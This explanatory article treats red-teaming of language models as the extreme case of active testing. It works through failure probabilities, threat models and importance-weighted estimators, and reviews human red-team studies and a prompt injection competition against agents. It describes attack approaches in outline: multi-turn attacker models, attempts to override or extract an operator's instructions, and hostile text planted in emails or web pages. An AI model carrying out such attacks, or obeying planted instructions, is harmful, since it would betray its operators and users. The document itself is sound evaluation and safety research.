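# Red-teaming language models as worst-case adaptive testing

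## What are red-teaming and active testing?

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a language model behave badly, so that its developers can find weaknesses before others exploit them. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that takes in text and generates text in reply. Red-teamers look for prompts, conversations or staged situations in which the model gives dangerous instructions, leaks private data or breaks its operator's rules.

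Active testing is a method from statistics and machine learning for estimating how often a model fails. It is used when each check costs money or takes an expert's time. The tester picks the cases expected to be most informative, often those where failure looks likely, and then adjusts the estimate to correct for that selection. The result is an estimate of an average, whereas red-teaming produces a collection of failures.

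### From a prompt to a verdict

A shop might use a language model to answer customers' messages and forbid it to invent refund terms. To test the model, a tester sends it one message, which is the test case (a test case can also be a whole conversation or a staged situation). The model under test, or target model, responds. A judge then decides whether the response is a failure, which here means stating a refund term that is not in the shop's policy.

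The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or a second language model working from a written marking scheme. In the interviews behind *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners explained that they turn to automated judges because their datasets are too large to read by hand. Automated judges make mistakes of their own. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, describes two classic ones: marking a refusal as harmful because the question was sensitive, and marking a compliant answer as safe because it opened with a disclaimer. Its judge first works out what harmful content the response actually contains and only then compares that with the request. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises evaluators to check any such judge against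 human verdicts on a representative sample. (The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.)

The response to the same message can also vary, because a language model normally picks each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities that it computes. A customer could get a correct answer on Monday and an invented ninety-day guarantee on Tuesday. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Even at zero, some variation remains, according to the network's guidance, because the provider's servers process requests in batches and the batching can alter the output.

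So a test case x has a failure probability, f(x), rather than a fixed outcome. This is the chance that the target model fails when it receives x once, with the judge and the settings held constant. If f(x) = 0.05, a single trial misses the problem 95% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − f(x))ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 trials and first reaches 95% at 59 trials.

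Some of the practitioners in the interview study were unsure whether a prompt should count as adversarial when its effects were inconsistent. f(x) doesn't require a yes or no, because it is the fraction of the time the prompt works, which repeated trials can estimate. *K2-Horizon* ran each prompt once per model, which is a reasonable way to estimate an average over many prompts but gives poor evidence about any single prompt.

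Spring and Bawa argue in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that ordinary software is unpredictable too, so AI systems are not special in often needing several trials before improper behaviour shows. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaw led to several deaths in 1986. The flaw was a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations run in the wrong order and is therefore hard to reproduce.

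### Averages and worst cases

Customers do not send every possible message equally often. The test distribution is the set of probabilities with which test cases would turn up if a tester drew them at random from the use that matters, in this case the shop's real traffic. The failure rate p is the average of f(x) over that distribution, or in symbols p = E[f(x)]. Some invented figures for the shop:

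| Kind of message | Share of traffic | f(x) | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, sizes, everything else | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary refund question | 9.9% | 0.01 | 0.00099 |
| Customer claims that staff already promised a refund | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

Adding the last column gives p = 0.00149, or about 15 invented refund terms in every 10,000 messages. This average is the right number for a manager who wants to know how many complaints to expect.

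The average doesn't show that the model fails half the time in the third row. The worst case within the distribution is the largest f(x) among messages that customers really send, which here is 0.5. The International Network's guidance makes the same distinction, telling evaluators to use mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

A customer who is set on extracting a written promise sends whatever works, so his messages are not a sample of the shop's normal traffic. He can type things no ordinary customer would, and if a message fails he can send it again. The relevant quantity is now the largest f(x) over all the messages he can send. It might be 0.9, on a message so rare in normal traffic that it has no visible effect on p. Almost any string of text has some tiny probability of arriving by chance, so this case differs from the previous one mostly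 in who chooses the message. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both cases by defining a robust system as one that keeps behaving as intended on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs that someone has designed to make it fail.

A threat model limits "everything he is able to send" by stating who the adversary is, what he wants, and what access and effort he has. *K2-Horizon* gives a short threat model in which the adversary is a user with no special privileges at an ordinary chat window. He may ask for harmful content outright, disguise what he wants, try to extract or override the operator's hidden instructions to the model, or spread his attempt over several turns. The models have no tools, so he cannot make them browse the web or run code.

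The worst case depends on the threat model. An adversary who can download a model and retrain it can make it state any refund term he likes, so testers learn little from finding that f(x) = 1 for him. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that the assumed adversary varies widely. In some papers he can only type prompts, in others he can tamper with the training data, and in others he has the computing power to search for attack strings automatically. They recommend that red-teamers state the threat model beforehand and ask whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's.

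### Four ways to choose test cases

In a fixed benchmark, the tester chooses the test cases in advance and gives them to every model in the same form, regardless of how the model answers. This makes scores comparable across models, but it also means developers can train on the test questions, deliberately or by accident.

In adaptive testing, earlier results influence which test case comes next. For example, a tester who sees two odd answers about gift cards might ask ten more questions about gift cards. The purpose can be to measure a system's behavior or to make it fail.

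Active testing is adaptive testing used for measurement. In *Active Testing* (2021), the tester has a large pool of inputs but can get correct answers for only a few, and uses the answers obtained so far to choose the next input. Because the chosen inputs are not typical of the pool, a plain average over them would be biased, so the tester reweights the results. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models.

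Red-teaming is adaptive testing to find failures. The team keeps the approaches that work and drops the rest, and it need not pick cases in proportion to how often they occur. Finding a single reproducible failure can be enough for the team to succeed.

The field often uses the term more loosely. *K2-Horizon* applies the name "benchmark-based red-teaming" to testing with a fixed suite of known adversarial and benign prompts. It acknowledges that the scores are probably optimistic because no attacker adapts to the model's responses, but using the same prompts and judge for every model allows a controlled comparison. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) separates benchmarking from red-teaming. Its evaluators first ran benchmarks of published attacks, and then a security team red-teamed the models, using eight attack strategies to expand 808 starting prompts into roughly 15,000,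 but much of this expansion applied preset rewriting patterns. Only the most advanced strategy was clearly adaptive. In it, an attacker model wrote each new turn of a conversation, up to twenty turns, and a judge model decided whether the attacker had reached its objective.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Feffer and colleagues date the formal use of the name "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, which had a red team model the behaviour of the Soviet Union while a blue team stood for the United States. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, ran simulations of this kind during the Cold War.

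Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified systems as a real intruder would and report the weaknesses. In the 1990s, teams doing much the same work were called "tiger teams".

Red-teaming reached AI companies only recently. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company has used outside red-teamers for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared that November, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to that point.

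The term "red-teaming" spread before people agreed on what it meant. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to mean organised testing to find weak points in an AI system, most often by a dedicated team using adversarial methods. Feffer and colleagues object that this definition leaves open which flaws count, who should take part and what should happen to the findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, an industry paper from 2023, acknowledges a "lack of clarity" about the term and defines it as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

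The forum's own case studies of red-teaming vary widely. At Microsoft, more than fifty staff experts probed the Bing chatbot in weekly sprints. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions designed to make another fail. Anthropic spent over 150 hours with biosecurity specialists to learn whether its model could help someone cause biological harm, which is closer to measuring a capability than to breaking a safeguard.

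Other definitions emphasise different features. Spring and Bawa define AI red-teaming by who does the testing, as safety and security evaluation by a third party. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and does not specify a method. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming that ought to cover the non-AI parts of a system as well. Majumdar and colleagues depart furthest from laboratory testing. They regard red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should question whether a system ought to exist before anyone builds it.

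Participants at a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods. But according to a footnote in CSET's write-up, some practitioners disagree, because the term now also covers safety testing in which nobody plays an attacker. Most of these definitions have little in common beyond the deliberate search for failure, so readers can't learn much from the statement "we red-teamed the model" unless they also know the threat model, who did the testing and what method they used.

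### One refund policy, three testers

Back to the shop, with the figures from the table. It can afford to have a person check 500 responses.

A benchmark builder uses that budget to test 500 messages drawn at random from past traffic. She keeps the list fixed and reruns it whenever the shop changes models. This is a fair test of the average, and it resembles real use, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for customer-facing applications. But with p = 0.00149, there is a 47% chance that all 500 responses are correct, in which case she could easily conclude that the model never invents refund terms. There is also a 61% chance that the list contains no message in which a customer claims an earlier promise.

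An active tester starts with a log of 20,000 past messages and a program that predicts, using little compute, where the model will go wrong. Suppose the predictions are good, and he checks all 20 messages that claim an earlier promise, 400 of the 1,980 ordinary refund questions, and 80 of the rest. On average, he finds 10 failures among the claimed promises and 4 among the refund questions. The raw failure rate, 14 in 500 or 2.8%, is nearly nineteen times too high because he checked a larger share of the messages likely to fail. He corrects for this by weighting each failure by the number of messages it represents, which is 1 for a claimed promise and 1,980/400 = 4.95 for a refund question. This gives 29.8 expected failures in 20,000 messages, which is the correct rate of 0.149%, and he has seen enough failures to identify which kinds of message produce them.

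The red team writes down a threat model instead of using the log. The attacker is a customer with a chat window, no inside knowledge and a free afternoon, who wants a written promise to show at the till. The team starts with claimed promises. The model's answers are firm about amounts but vague about deadlines, so the team focuses on deadlines. After about thirty more conversations, it finds one in which the model grants a ninety-day window that does not exist. The team repeats that conversation ten times, and the model fails in nine.

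Those nine failures put f(x) near 0.9 for one conversation. They don't change the estimate of p, because nothing like that conversation occurs in the log. The shop has a specific flaw to fix, which a patient customer could have found in an afternoon, but it doesn't know how many other flaws there are. As CSET points out, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none.

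## In what sense is red-teaming the extreme case of active testing?

The shop's active tester and its red team both looked for messages on which the model would fail. The tester still used some of his checks on ordinary messages because he needed to estimate the average failure rate, but the red team skipped them. They differ in how strongly they favour cases that are likely to fail. A mild preference makes the estimated failure rate more accurate for the same number of checks, while an extreme one finds failures very quickly but ruins the estimate. The formulas behind active testing express this preference exactly, with a single exponent that sets its strength.

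### How a skewed sample can give a fair average

Let N be the number of inputs in the tester's pool and M his label budget, the number of inputs he can get correct answers for. In *Active Testing*, he wants to estimate the average loss over the whole pool, where the loss measures how badly the model did on one input. In the shop example, the loss is 1 if the model invents a refund term and 0 if it doesn't, so the average loss is the failure rate.

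The estimate from a random sample is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. To see why picking failures helps, suppose a tester already knows every loss and picks each input with probability proportional to its loss. An input with twice the loss is then twice as likely to be picked, but the correction for this halves its weight, so loss times weight is the same for every input. One label would therefore give him the exact average. The researchers confirmed this by letting the sampler see the true losses. A real tester doesn't know the losses, but the closer his guesses are, the less his estimate will vary from run to run.

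In active testing, a second model, called the surrogate, assigns probabilities to the possible correct answers for each input. The tester compares the target model's answer with those probabilities to calculate the expected loss, then samples the next input with probability proportional to that loss and obtains its label. The tester can retrain the surrogate on the new label before sampling again.

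A good surrogate makes different mistakes from the target. Using the target's own uncertainty takes the least computation, but then its confident errors are never checked. For an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, this method did worse than random picking. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, an older kind of model that takes a vote among many decision trees and needs less computation. The researchers thought it succeeded because it was a different kind of model, so it could catch mistakes that models similar to the target also made.

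The correction for this skewed choice is an estimator called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), which gives each result an importance weight:

R̂ = (1/M) × (v₁L₁ + v₂L₂ + … + v_M L_M)

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1]

R̂ is the estimated average loss. The subscript m numbers the checks in order, Lₘ is the loss found at check m, and vₘ is its importance weight. qₘ is the probability that the tester assigned to the input at check m just before drawing it.

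At check m there are N − m + 1 inputs left, so a random draw would have qₘ = 1/(N − m + 1). The square bracket is then 0 and the weight is 1. Suppose instead that the tester checks 500 of the shop's 20,000 messages, and the first was twice as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw. The bracket is −½, the fraction in front is 19,500/19,999, and the weight is about 0.51. The fraction is needed because the tester never checks the same message twice. If he checked the whole pool, it would be 0 and every message would have a weight of 1.

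The weights remove the bias however bad the surrogate is, as long as every input that could add to the loss has some chance of being selected. But a bad surrogate can make the estimate less precise. If it leads the tester to give an input a tiny qₘ and the model then fails on that input, 1/qₘ is enormous and that one result dominates the estimate. The researchers therefore set a minimum probability for every input. Using groups of separately trained neural networks as surrogates, they matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter as many labels on the simpler image sets and about half as many on a harder set with 100 classes.

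Those gains aren't guaranteed. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, compared LURE with random sampling at 500 labels over 1,000 trials. On one regression dataset, LURE's median squared error was about 1/29 of random sampling's. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, LURE's error was nearly twice random sampling's. Random sampling also did better on two image datasets with more classes. They suspect that the surrogate approximated the true losses poorly. Their own method takes predictions from a strong off-the-shelf model for the whole pool and uses the labels to correct them, which cut the error on CIFAR-10 to roughly a tenth of random sampling's.

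### Active testing on language models

The first obstacle with language models was the amount of computation, because the original method retrains the surrogate as labels arrive and runs both the surrogate and the target over the whole pool. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* avoids the retraining by giving a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and then using it, unchanged, as the surrogate. The researchers tested versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on four kinds of text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

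With budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in estimation error compared with random sampling was 32% across all settings. The 7-billion-parameter model worked as a surrogate for the one ten times its size. The tester could choose inputs using only the surrogate's uncertainty, without first running the target on the pool.

Active testing failed badly in one case, where the large model was both surrogate and target on film reviews. The researchers found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest losses had the wrong label. Once they removed all 136 reviews above a somewhat lower loss threshold, active testing worked again. It had also worked with the smaller surrogate, despite the same bad labels. A plausible explanation is that the two large models both gave the right answer a high probability, so these reviews had very small selection probabilities, and a wrong label produced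 a large loss with a large weight. If so, a judge's mistakes do the most damage on the cases that the tester thought safest.

A tester normally runs the procedure only once, so he also needs to know how far off his estimate might be. The researchers estimated this by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for the error contained the true value 88% of the time by one count, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that the intervals have no theoretical guarantee, because resampling treats the losses as independent, which they aren't.

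These tasks all had a short list of possible answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried LURE on models that write free text before settling on an answer, and it did not beat random sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They first suspected the uncertainty score, which rose whenever the surrogate phrased the same answer in different ways. They switched to semantic entropy, which groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups, but LURE still did worse than random sampling. They concluded that the problem was the weights. The surrogate often had low uncertainty on questions where the target's uncertainty was high, which gave those questions small selection probabilities and very large weights.

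Their replacement does not weight questions individually. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the tester sorts the pool into five bands by the semantic entropy of those answers. He draws at random within each band, so all questions in a band carry the same weight. He divides the labels among the bands using a rule from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which gives more labels to larger bands and to bands with more varied results. For pass-or-fail results with failure rate f, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), which the tester approximates from how often the surrogate's ten answers agree.

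With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28%. It needed 22.9% fewer labels on average to match random sampling's precision. For GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30.

The reduction in error is modest, and a better surrogate would not have added much under this scheme. In one set of trials, the mean squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, and an allocation that used the target's true variation in each band only lowered it to 82.8%. The rule also favors hard questions only mildly, far less than red-teaming does. It adds a constant of 0.75 to a standard deviation that cannot exceed 0.5, so no band gets more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another.

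*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) also sorts the pool into groups, but by the target model's internal activity as it processes each prompt. A tester who can only send messages to a commercial model can't see that activity.

### One predictor for estimating and for searching

On most benchmarks, models fail often enough that even a small random sample contains some failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that fail so rarely that random testing may find no failures. The systems were agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), not language models. One drove a car in a racing simulator and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated human body on its feet and failed if the body fell.

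A test case x was a starting condition, either the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. Chance events after the start could change the outcome, so each x had a failure probability f(x), as a prompt does. The researchers trained a predictor of f(x) that needed little compute and used it for two jobs.

In risk estimation, the tester wants the failure rate p. Write d(x) for the probability of x under the test distribution and q(x) for its probability under the proposal distribution that he actually draws from. He runs n tests, records C = 1 for a failure and C = 0 otherwise, and averages the weighted results:

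p̂ = average of [d(x)/q(x)] × C

The ratio d(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. It is simpler than LURE's because the tester may draw the same case twice. The best proposal, meaning the one that makes p̂ vary least, is

q(x) ∝ d(x) × √f(x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

In failure search, the tester's only goal is to find a failure in as few tests as possible. The best adversary finds the x with the largest f(x) and tries it repeatedly until the model fails, which takes 1/f(x) tests on average.

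Both rules assume that the tester knows f. If the tester has only a predictor of f, the case with the highest predicted value may be one where the predictor is wrong, and the tester could keep repeating it forever. So Uesato and colleagues drew a new batch of starting conditions from the test distribution before each run, 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted failure probability.

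### Why the square root?

It seems natural to test a case in proportion to how often it fails. The square root comes from the randomness of the outcome. Each test contributes [d(x)/q(x)] × C to the average, and the variance of that contribution is its mean square minus p². Because C is 0 or 1, C² equals C, so the mean square is

sum over all x of d(x)² f(x) / q(x)

The tester chooses probabilities q(x) that add up to 1 and make this sum as small as possible. At the best q, shifting a little probability from one case to another can't reduce the sum, so d(x)² f(x) / q(x)² must be the same for every x. This means q(x) is proportional to d(x)√f(x).

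Suppose two equally common prompts have failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. The first causes a hundred times as many failures, but the best tester checks it only ten times as often. If the tester checked it a hundred times as often, failures on the second prompt would be very rare in the sample, and each would carry a hundred times the weight of a failure on the first, so the estimate would jump whenever one appeared. If the tester checked both equally, half the tests would go to a prompt that provides almost no information.

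When outcomes aren't random, f(x) is either 0 or 1, so taking its square root changes nothing. This explains why *Active Testing* arrives at a different rule, with probability proportional to expected loss and no square root. It first derives the rule for a tester who knows every loss, then replaces the known loss with the expected loss. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues argue for making this replacement one step earlier, in the variance formula, where the loss is squared. The probability is then proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss. For a pass-or-fail loss this is √f(x), which agrees with Uesato and colleagues.

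### What the predictor achieved

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate p, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate p, guided estimation | 750 | 15,000 |
| Speed-up | 14 times | 34 times |

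An episode is one run of the agent from a starting condition. The search figures are medians over five agents, so the median speed-up differs slightly from the ratio of the two rows above it. "Estimate p" means estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

Even about 300,000 episodes of random testing, as many as the humanoid's entire training used, would have had roughly a 6.5% chance of finding no failure. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a failure. Guided search took 6 minutes, after 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

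The same predictor sped up the search for failures far more than it sped up the estimation of p. A search can stop at the first failure of any kind, while an estimate must account for every kind of failure that contributes to p. Selecting more strongly for predicted failures helped the search even more. The median number of episodes needed to find a humanoid failure fell from 33 to 11 with batches ten times as large, and rose to 173 with batches a tenth of the size.

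Estimation also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different stages of training. Random testing recorded no failures in 36 of them, so those 36 could not be ranked. The guided estimates quickly ruled out the weak versions and led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

All of this assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in ways related to the finished one. The finished humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes, far too seldom for a predictor to learn from, so Uesato and colleagues used the records of earlier, clumsier versions. The predictor has to get the pattern of failures right, but not their overall level. If it overstates every f(x) by a factor of ten, the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and the same starting conditions still rank highest. Uesato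 and colleagues concede that the method falls short if the finished agent fails in entirely new ways.

A simpler search, which replayed the exact starting conditions that had caused failures in training, gave a small sign of how this can go wrong. It usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but for one of the five agents it reproduced none of the old failures.

For language models, older or smaller models are the natural stand-ins for the clumsier agents. The evidence is mixed on whether they fail on the same inputs as the target. Small surrogates worked well on the classification tasks in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, but Liu and colleagues found that in free text, the questions that were hard for the surrogate often differed from those that were hard for the target. Neither group studied adversarial prompts, where safety training may have removed from the target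 the failures that a weaker model still has.

### From estimating to searching, one exponent at a time

Replace the square root with an arbitrary power a:

q(x) ∝ d(x) × f(x)ᵃ

When the exponent a is 0, the tester samples at random from the test distribution, and when it is ½, he uses the best proposal for estimating p. Uesato and colleagues include a in their method as a setting to adjust if the predictor's estimates are too high or too low, but it can also describe how a tester's aim changes.

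Suppose the prompts fall into three groups, and all the prompts in a group have the same failure probability f. Group A makes up 99% of the test distribution and has f = 0.0001. Group B makes up 0.99% and has f = 0.01. Group C makes up 0.01% and has f = 0.5. The failure rate is p = 0.000099 + 0.000099 + 0.00005 = 0.000248.

| a | Tests spent on A, B and C | Tests per failure | Variance of one weighted test |
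|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99%, 0.99%, 0.01% | 4,032 | 0.00025 |
| ½ | 90.3%, 9.0%, 0.6% | 237 | 0.00012 |
| 1 | 39.9%, 39.9%, 20.2% | 9.5 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.04%, 3.8%, 96.2% | 2.1 | 0.26 |

Raising a from 0 to ½ makes failures turn up 17 times as often. It also halves the variance, so the tester needs half as many tests for the same precision.

At a = 1 he sees a failure about every ten tests, but the variance is back where random sampling had it. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. The mean square of a weighted test is the average of fᵃ multiplied by the average of f¹⁻ᵃ, both taken over the test distribution, and swapping a for 1 − a leaves that product unchanged. So the tester finds failures more than 400 times as often as he would at random and knows the average no better. (Proportional picking does help if many cases can't fail at all, like the 90% of harmless messages in the shop's log,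 because he saves the checks that he would have spent on them.)

At a = 2, nearly half the tests find a failure, but the variance is about a thousand times that of random sampling. If the tester runs 1,000 tests, about 962 go to group C. In roughly 68% of such runs, he sees no failure in A or B, and his estimate is near 0.00005, a fifth of the true rate. Very rarely, a group A prompt fails. That failure has a weight of 2,600 and adds 2.6 to the estimate, giving an impossible failure rate of over 260%. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because these rare, very high estimates balance the many low ones.

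As a grows without limit, all the tests go to the prompts with the largest f, which is the best adversary for failure search. The weighted average then settles at 0.00005, which is group C's contribution alone. Neither *Active Testing* nor Uesato and colleagues state this limit, but it follows directly from their formulas. Red-teaming is the extreme case of active testing in the sense that the tester puts so much weight on finding failures that he can no longer estimate the average from his data.

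### Two related methods

Computerized adaptive testing, which some school and professional exams use, picks each question based on the answers so far. The most informative question for measuring a test-taker's ability is one whose difficulty is close to that ability. In the simplest models, this means the person has an even chance of getting it right. A question that someone will almost certainly get wrong gives little information about their level, so the exam avoids it. A red team is looking for failures, so a prompt on which the model fails 99% of the time is very useful to it.

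Adaptive stress testing began in aviation, where engineers used it on software that keeps aircraft from colliding. A search program controls the chance events in a simulation, such as sensor noise or another pilot's turns, and earns a reward for causing a failure and more for doing so with likely events. The aim is to find the most probable route to failure, so the search favours a high d(x) × f(x) rather than a high f(x) alone. If each of the three groups above were a single prompt, the search would rank A and B, at 0.000099 each, above C, at 0.00005. This makes sense when failures happen by chance, but an attacker has no reason to care whether his message is likely.

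### Where the comparison breaks down

Every proposal in this family contains d(x), so even with an enormous exponent the tester only picks cases that could come up in the test distribution. Uesato and colleagues deliberately restricted their adversary to inputs from the distribution on which the agent was trained. A red team leaves the family as soon as someone writes a prompt that is not in any pool. Nobody can say how likely the shop's ninety-day conversation was in normal traffic, so its importance weight has no usable numerator. Red-teaming therefore both pushes the exponent to its limit and widens the set of cases from what customers send to whatever the threat model allows.

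The denominator, qₘ, is usually missing too. LURE lets this probability depend on all the earlier results, but the tester has to choose at random and know the probabilities, as *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) points out. A red-teamer who moves from refund amounts to refund deadlines on a hunch can't say whether she had a 5% or a 50% chance of doing so, let alone how likely she was to choose those exact words. A program that samples its prompts from a language model could at least record their probabilities.

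Kossen and colleagues avoid the requirement by not using weights. They train the surrogate on the labels the tester has collected, then average its predicted losses over the whole pool, so the tester can pick inputs in any way. In principle, a red team's findings could help train such a surrogate, but the estimate would then depend on its predictions for all the ordinary cases the red team never checked. On language models, with fixed surrogates that need little compute, this estimator did worse than LURE in most of the comparisons in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*.

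Red teams also want to find more than one flaw. The ideal search ends at the first failure, and running the same x again would only reproduce a known flaw. To find others, the team has to move to prompts with a lower f(x) that fail for other reasons, and no value of a describes that search.

Finally, attackers change the test distribution. Group C is 0.01% of traffic because few people have thought of those prompts. If someone posts them online and they grow to 1% of traffic, the failure rate rises from 0.000248 to about 0.0052, 21 times higher, even though every f(x) is the same as before. An estimate made before the post would have been correct then but far too low a week later.

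The largest f(x) is more reliable when traffic changes, because the failure rate can't go above 0.5 however traffic shifts among the three groups. An attacker who controlled the whole test distribution would put all of it on group C, so the largest f is also the average under the attacker's best distribution. This limit applies only to prompts already on the list, and an attacker may write new ones.

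## How do human red teams build test cases, and what have they found?

A human red team writes new prompts instead of drawing them from an existing pool. The organisers first define a threat model, then recruit and brief testers. Each tester sends a message, reads the response and decides what to try next. Afterwards, the organisers rate the transcripts, group the findings and test again once the developer has made a fix. Their decisions at each step affect which failures the team can find.

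*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes these decisions in unusual detail. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, paid 324 people to attack the company's models and released the resulting 38,961 attacks for others to study.

### From threat model to retest

The threat model determines what a tester may see and change. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition to attack AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. Each attacker controlled part of one item the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know so much, so the success rates probably overstate how often comparable attacks would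 work in practice. But the agent responded only once, so nobody could discover an attack that builds up over several exchanges.

Recruitment determines what a red team knows. Ganguli and colleagues mostly hired crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Their models were trained on code as well as ordinary text, but none of the attacks tested whether the models could write harmful programs. The researchers thought more specialised testers might have tried this. Screening can also narrow the team. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered rewards for breaking one of Anthropic's safeguards and chose testers partly for their ethical judgement. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes the testers less like the people the safeguard is meant to stop.

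Instructions to testers can be open or specific. Ganguli and colleagues asked people to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", gave a few example topics and left "harmful" undefined. This encouraged invention, but the testers mostly tried familiar subjects such as discrimination, hate speech and violence. Sharma and colleagues instead gave their testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These testers knew what counted as success but had no reason to look for other dangerous questions.

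Feedback and pay influence how testers adapt as they probe the model. In the 2022 study, the interface showed two responses at each turn and asked the tester to pick the more harmful one. This gave testers twice as many chances to catch a failure and produced training data. Most testers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however carefully they worked. Some saved time by reusing one sentence with a few words changed, which added many attacks but few new ideas.

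Next, someone has to rate the transcripts. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same five-point scale the original tester used. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 across the three reviewers and the original tester. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original tester. With agreement this low, a team can easily overlook a subtle failure or record one that other people would dismiss. Raters without the relevant expertise also can't tell whether confidently written chemical instructions would work.

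The team then groups the failures so that developers can see patterns. In the 2022 study, reviewers labelled each of those 1,000 conversations with up to two of twenty topics. They often chose "Other", so a fixed list would have hidden some of what the testers found. A large group may also reflect only the habits of one busy tester, because about 50 people produced roughly 80% of all the attacks.

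Finally, the developer makes a fix and the team tests again. The easiest retest is to replay the old attacks, but randomness makes a single replay unreliable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. The team therefore has to replay each attack several times, which shows only whether the fix blocks the old attacks. To find out whether a slightly changed attack would still work, the testers have to probe again.

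### Did larger models become harder to break?

Ganguli and colleagues compared models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), with four versions of each. The plain version had one sample conversation in its prompt, so that it would respond like an assistant. The prompted version had fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The rejection-sampling version wrote sixteen responses, and a separate scoring model picked the two least harmful. The last version was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to earn higher scores from the same kind of scoring model.

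The testers didn't know which version they were attacking. The 52-billion-parameter prompted model received 17,739 attacks, because the researchers used those conversations to train the scoring models. Each of the other eleven received between 1,151 and 3,081.

Testers considered about 35% of their own attacks successful, and by these ratings, model size made no clear difference for any version. By the scoring model's ratings, the RLHF models became harder to attack successfully as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend. The abstract reports the RLHF result as a main finding, but RLHF had already trained those models to earn high scores from a scoring model, and each larger model had trained with a larger scorer. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect better optimisation for the scorer. The testers' ratings avoid this problem, but raters often disagreed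 about what counted as a success.

The prompted version did no better than the plain one on either measure. This surprised the researchers because the fourteen samples had made models noticeably less toxic on fixed test prompts in their earlier work. They suspected that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than their testers. If so, the improvement on the fixed test was real but disappeared once people could adapt.

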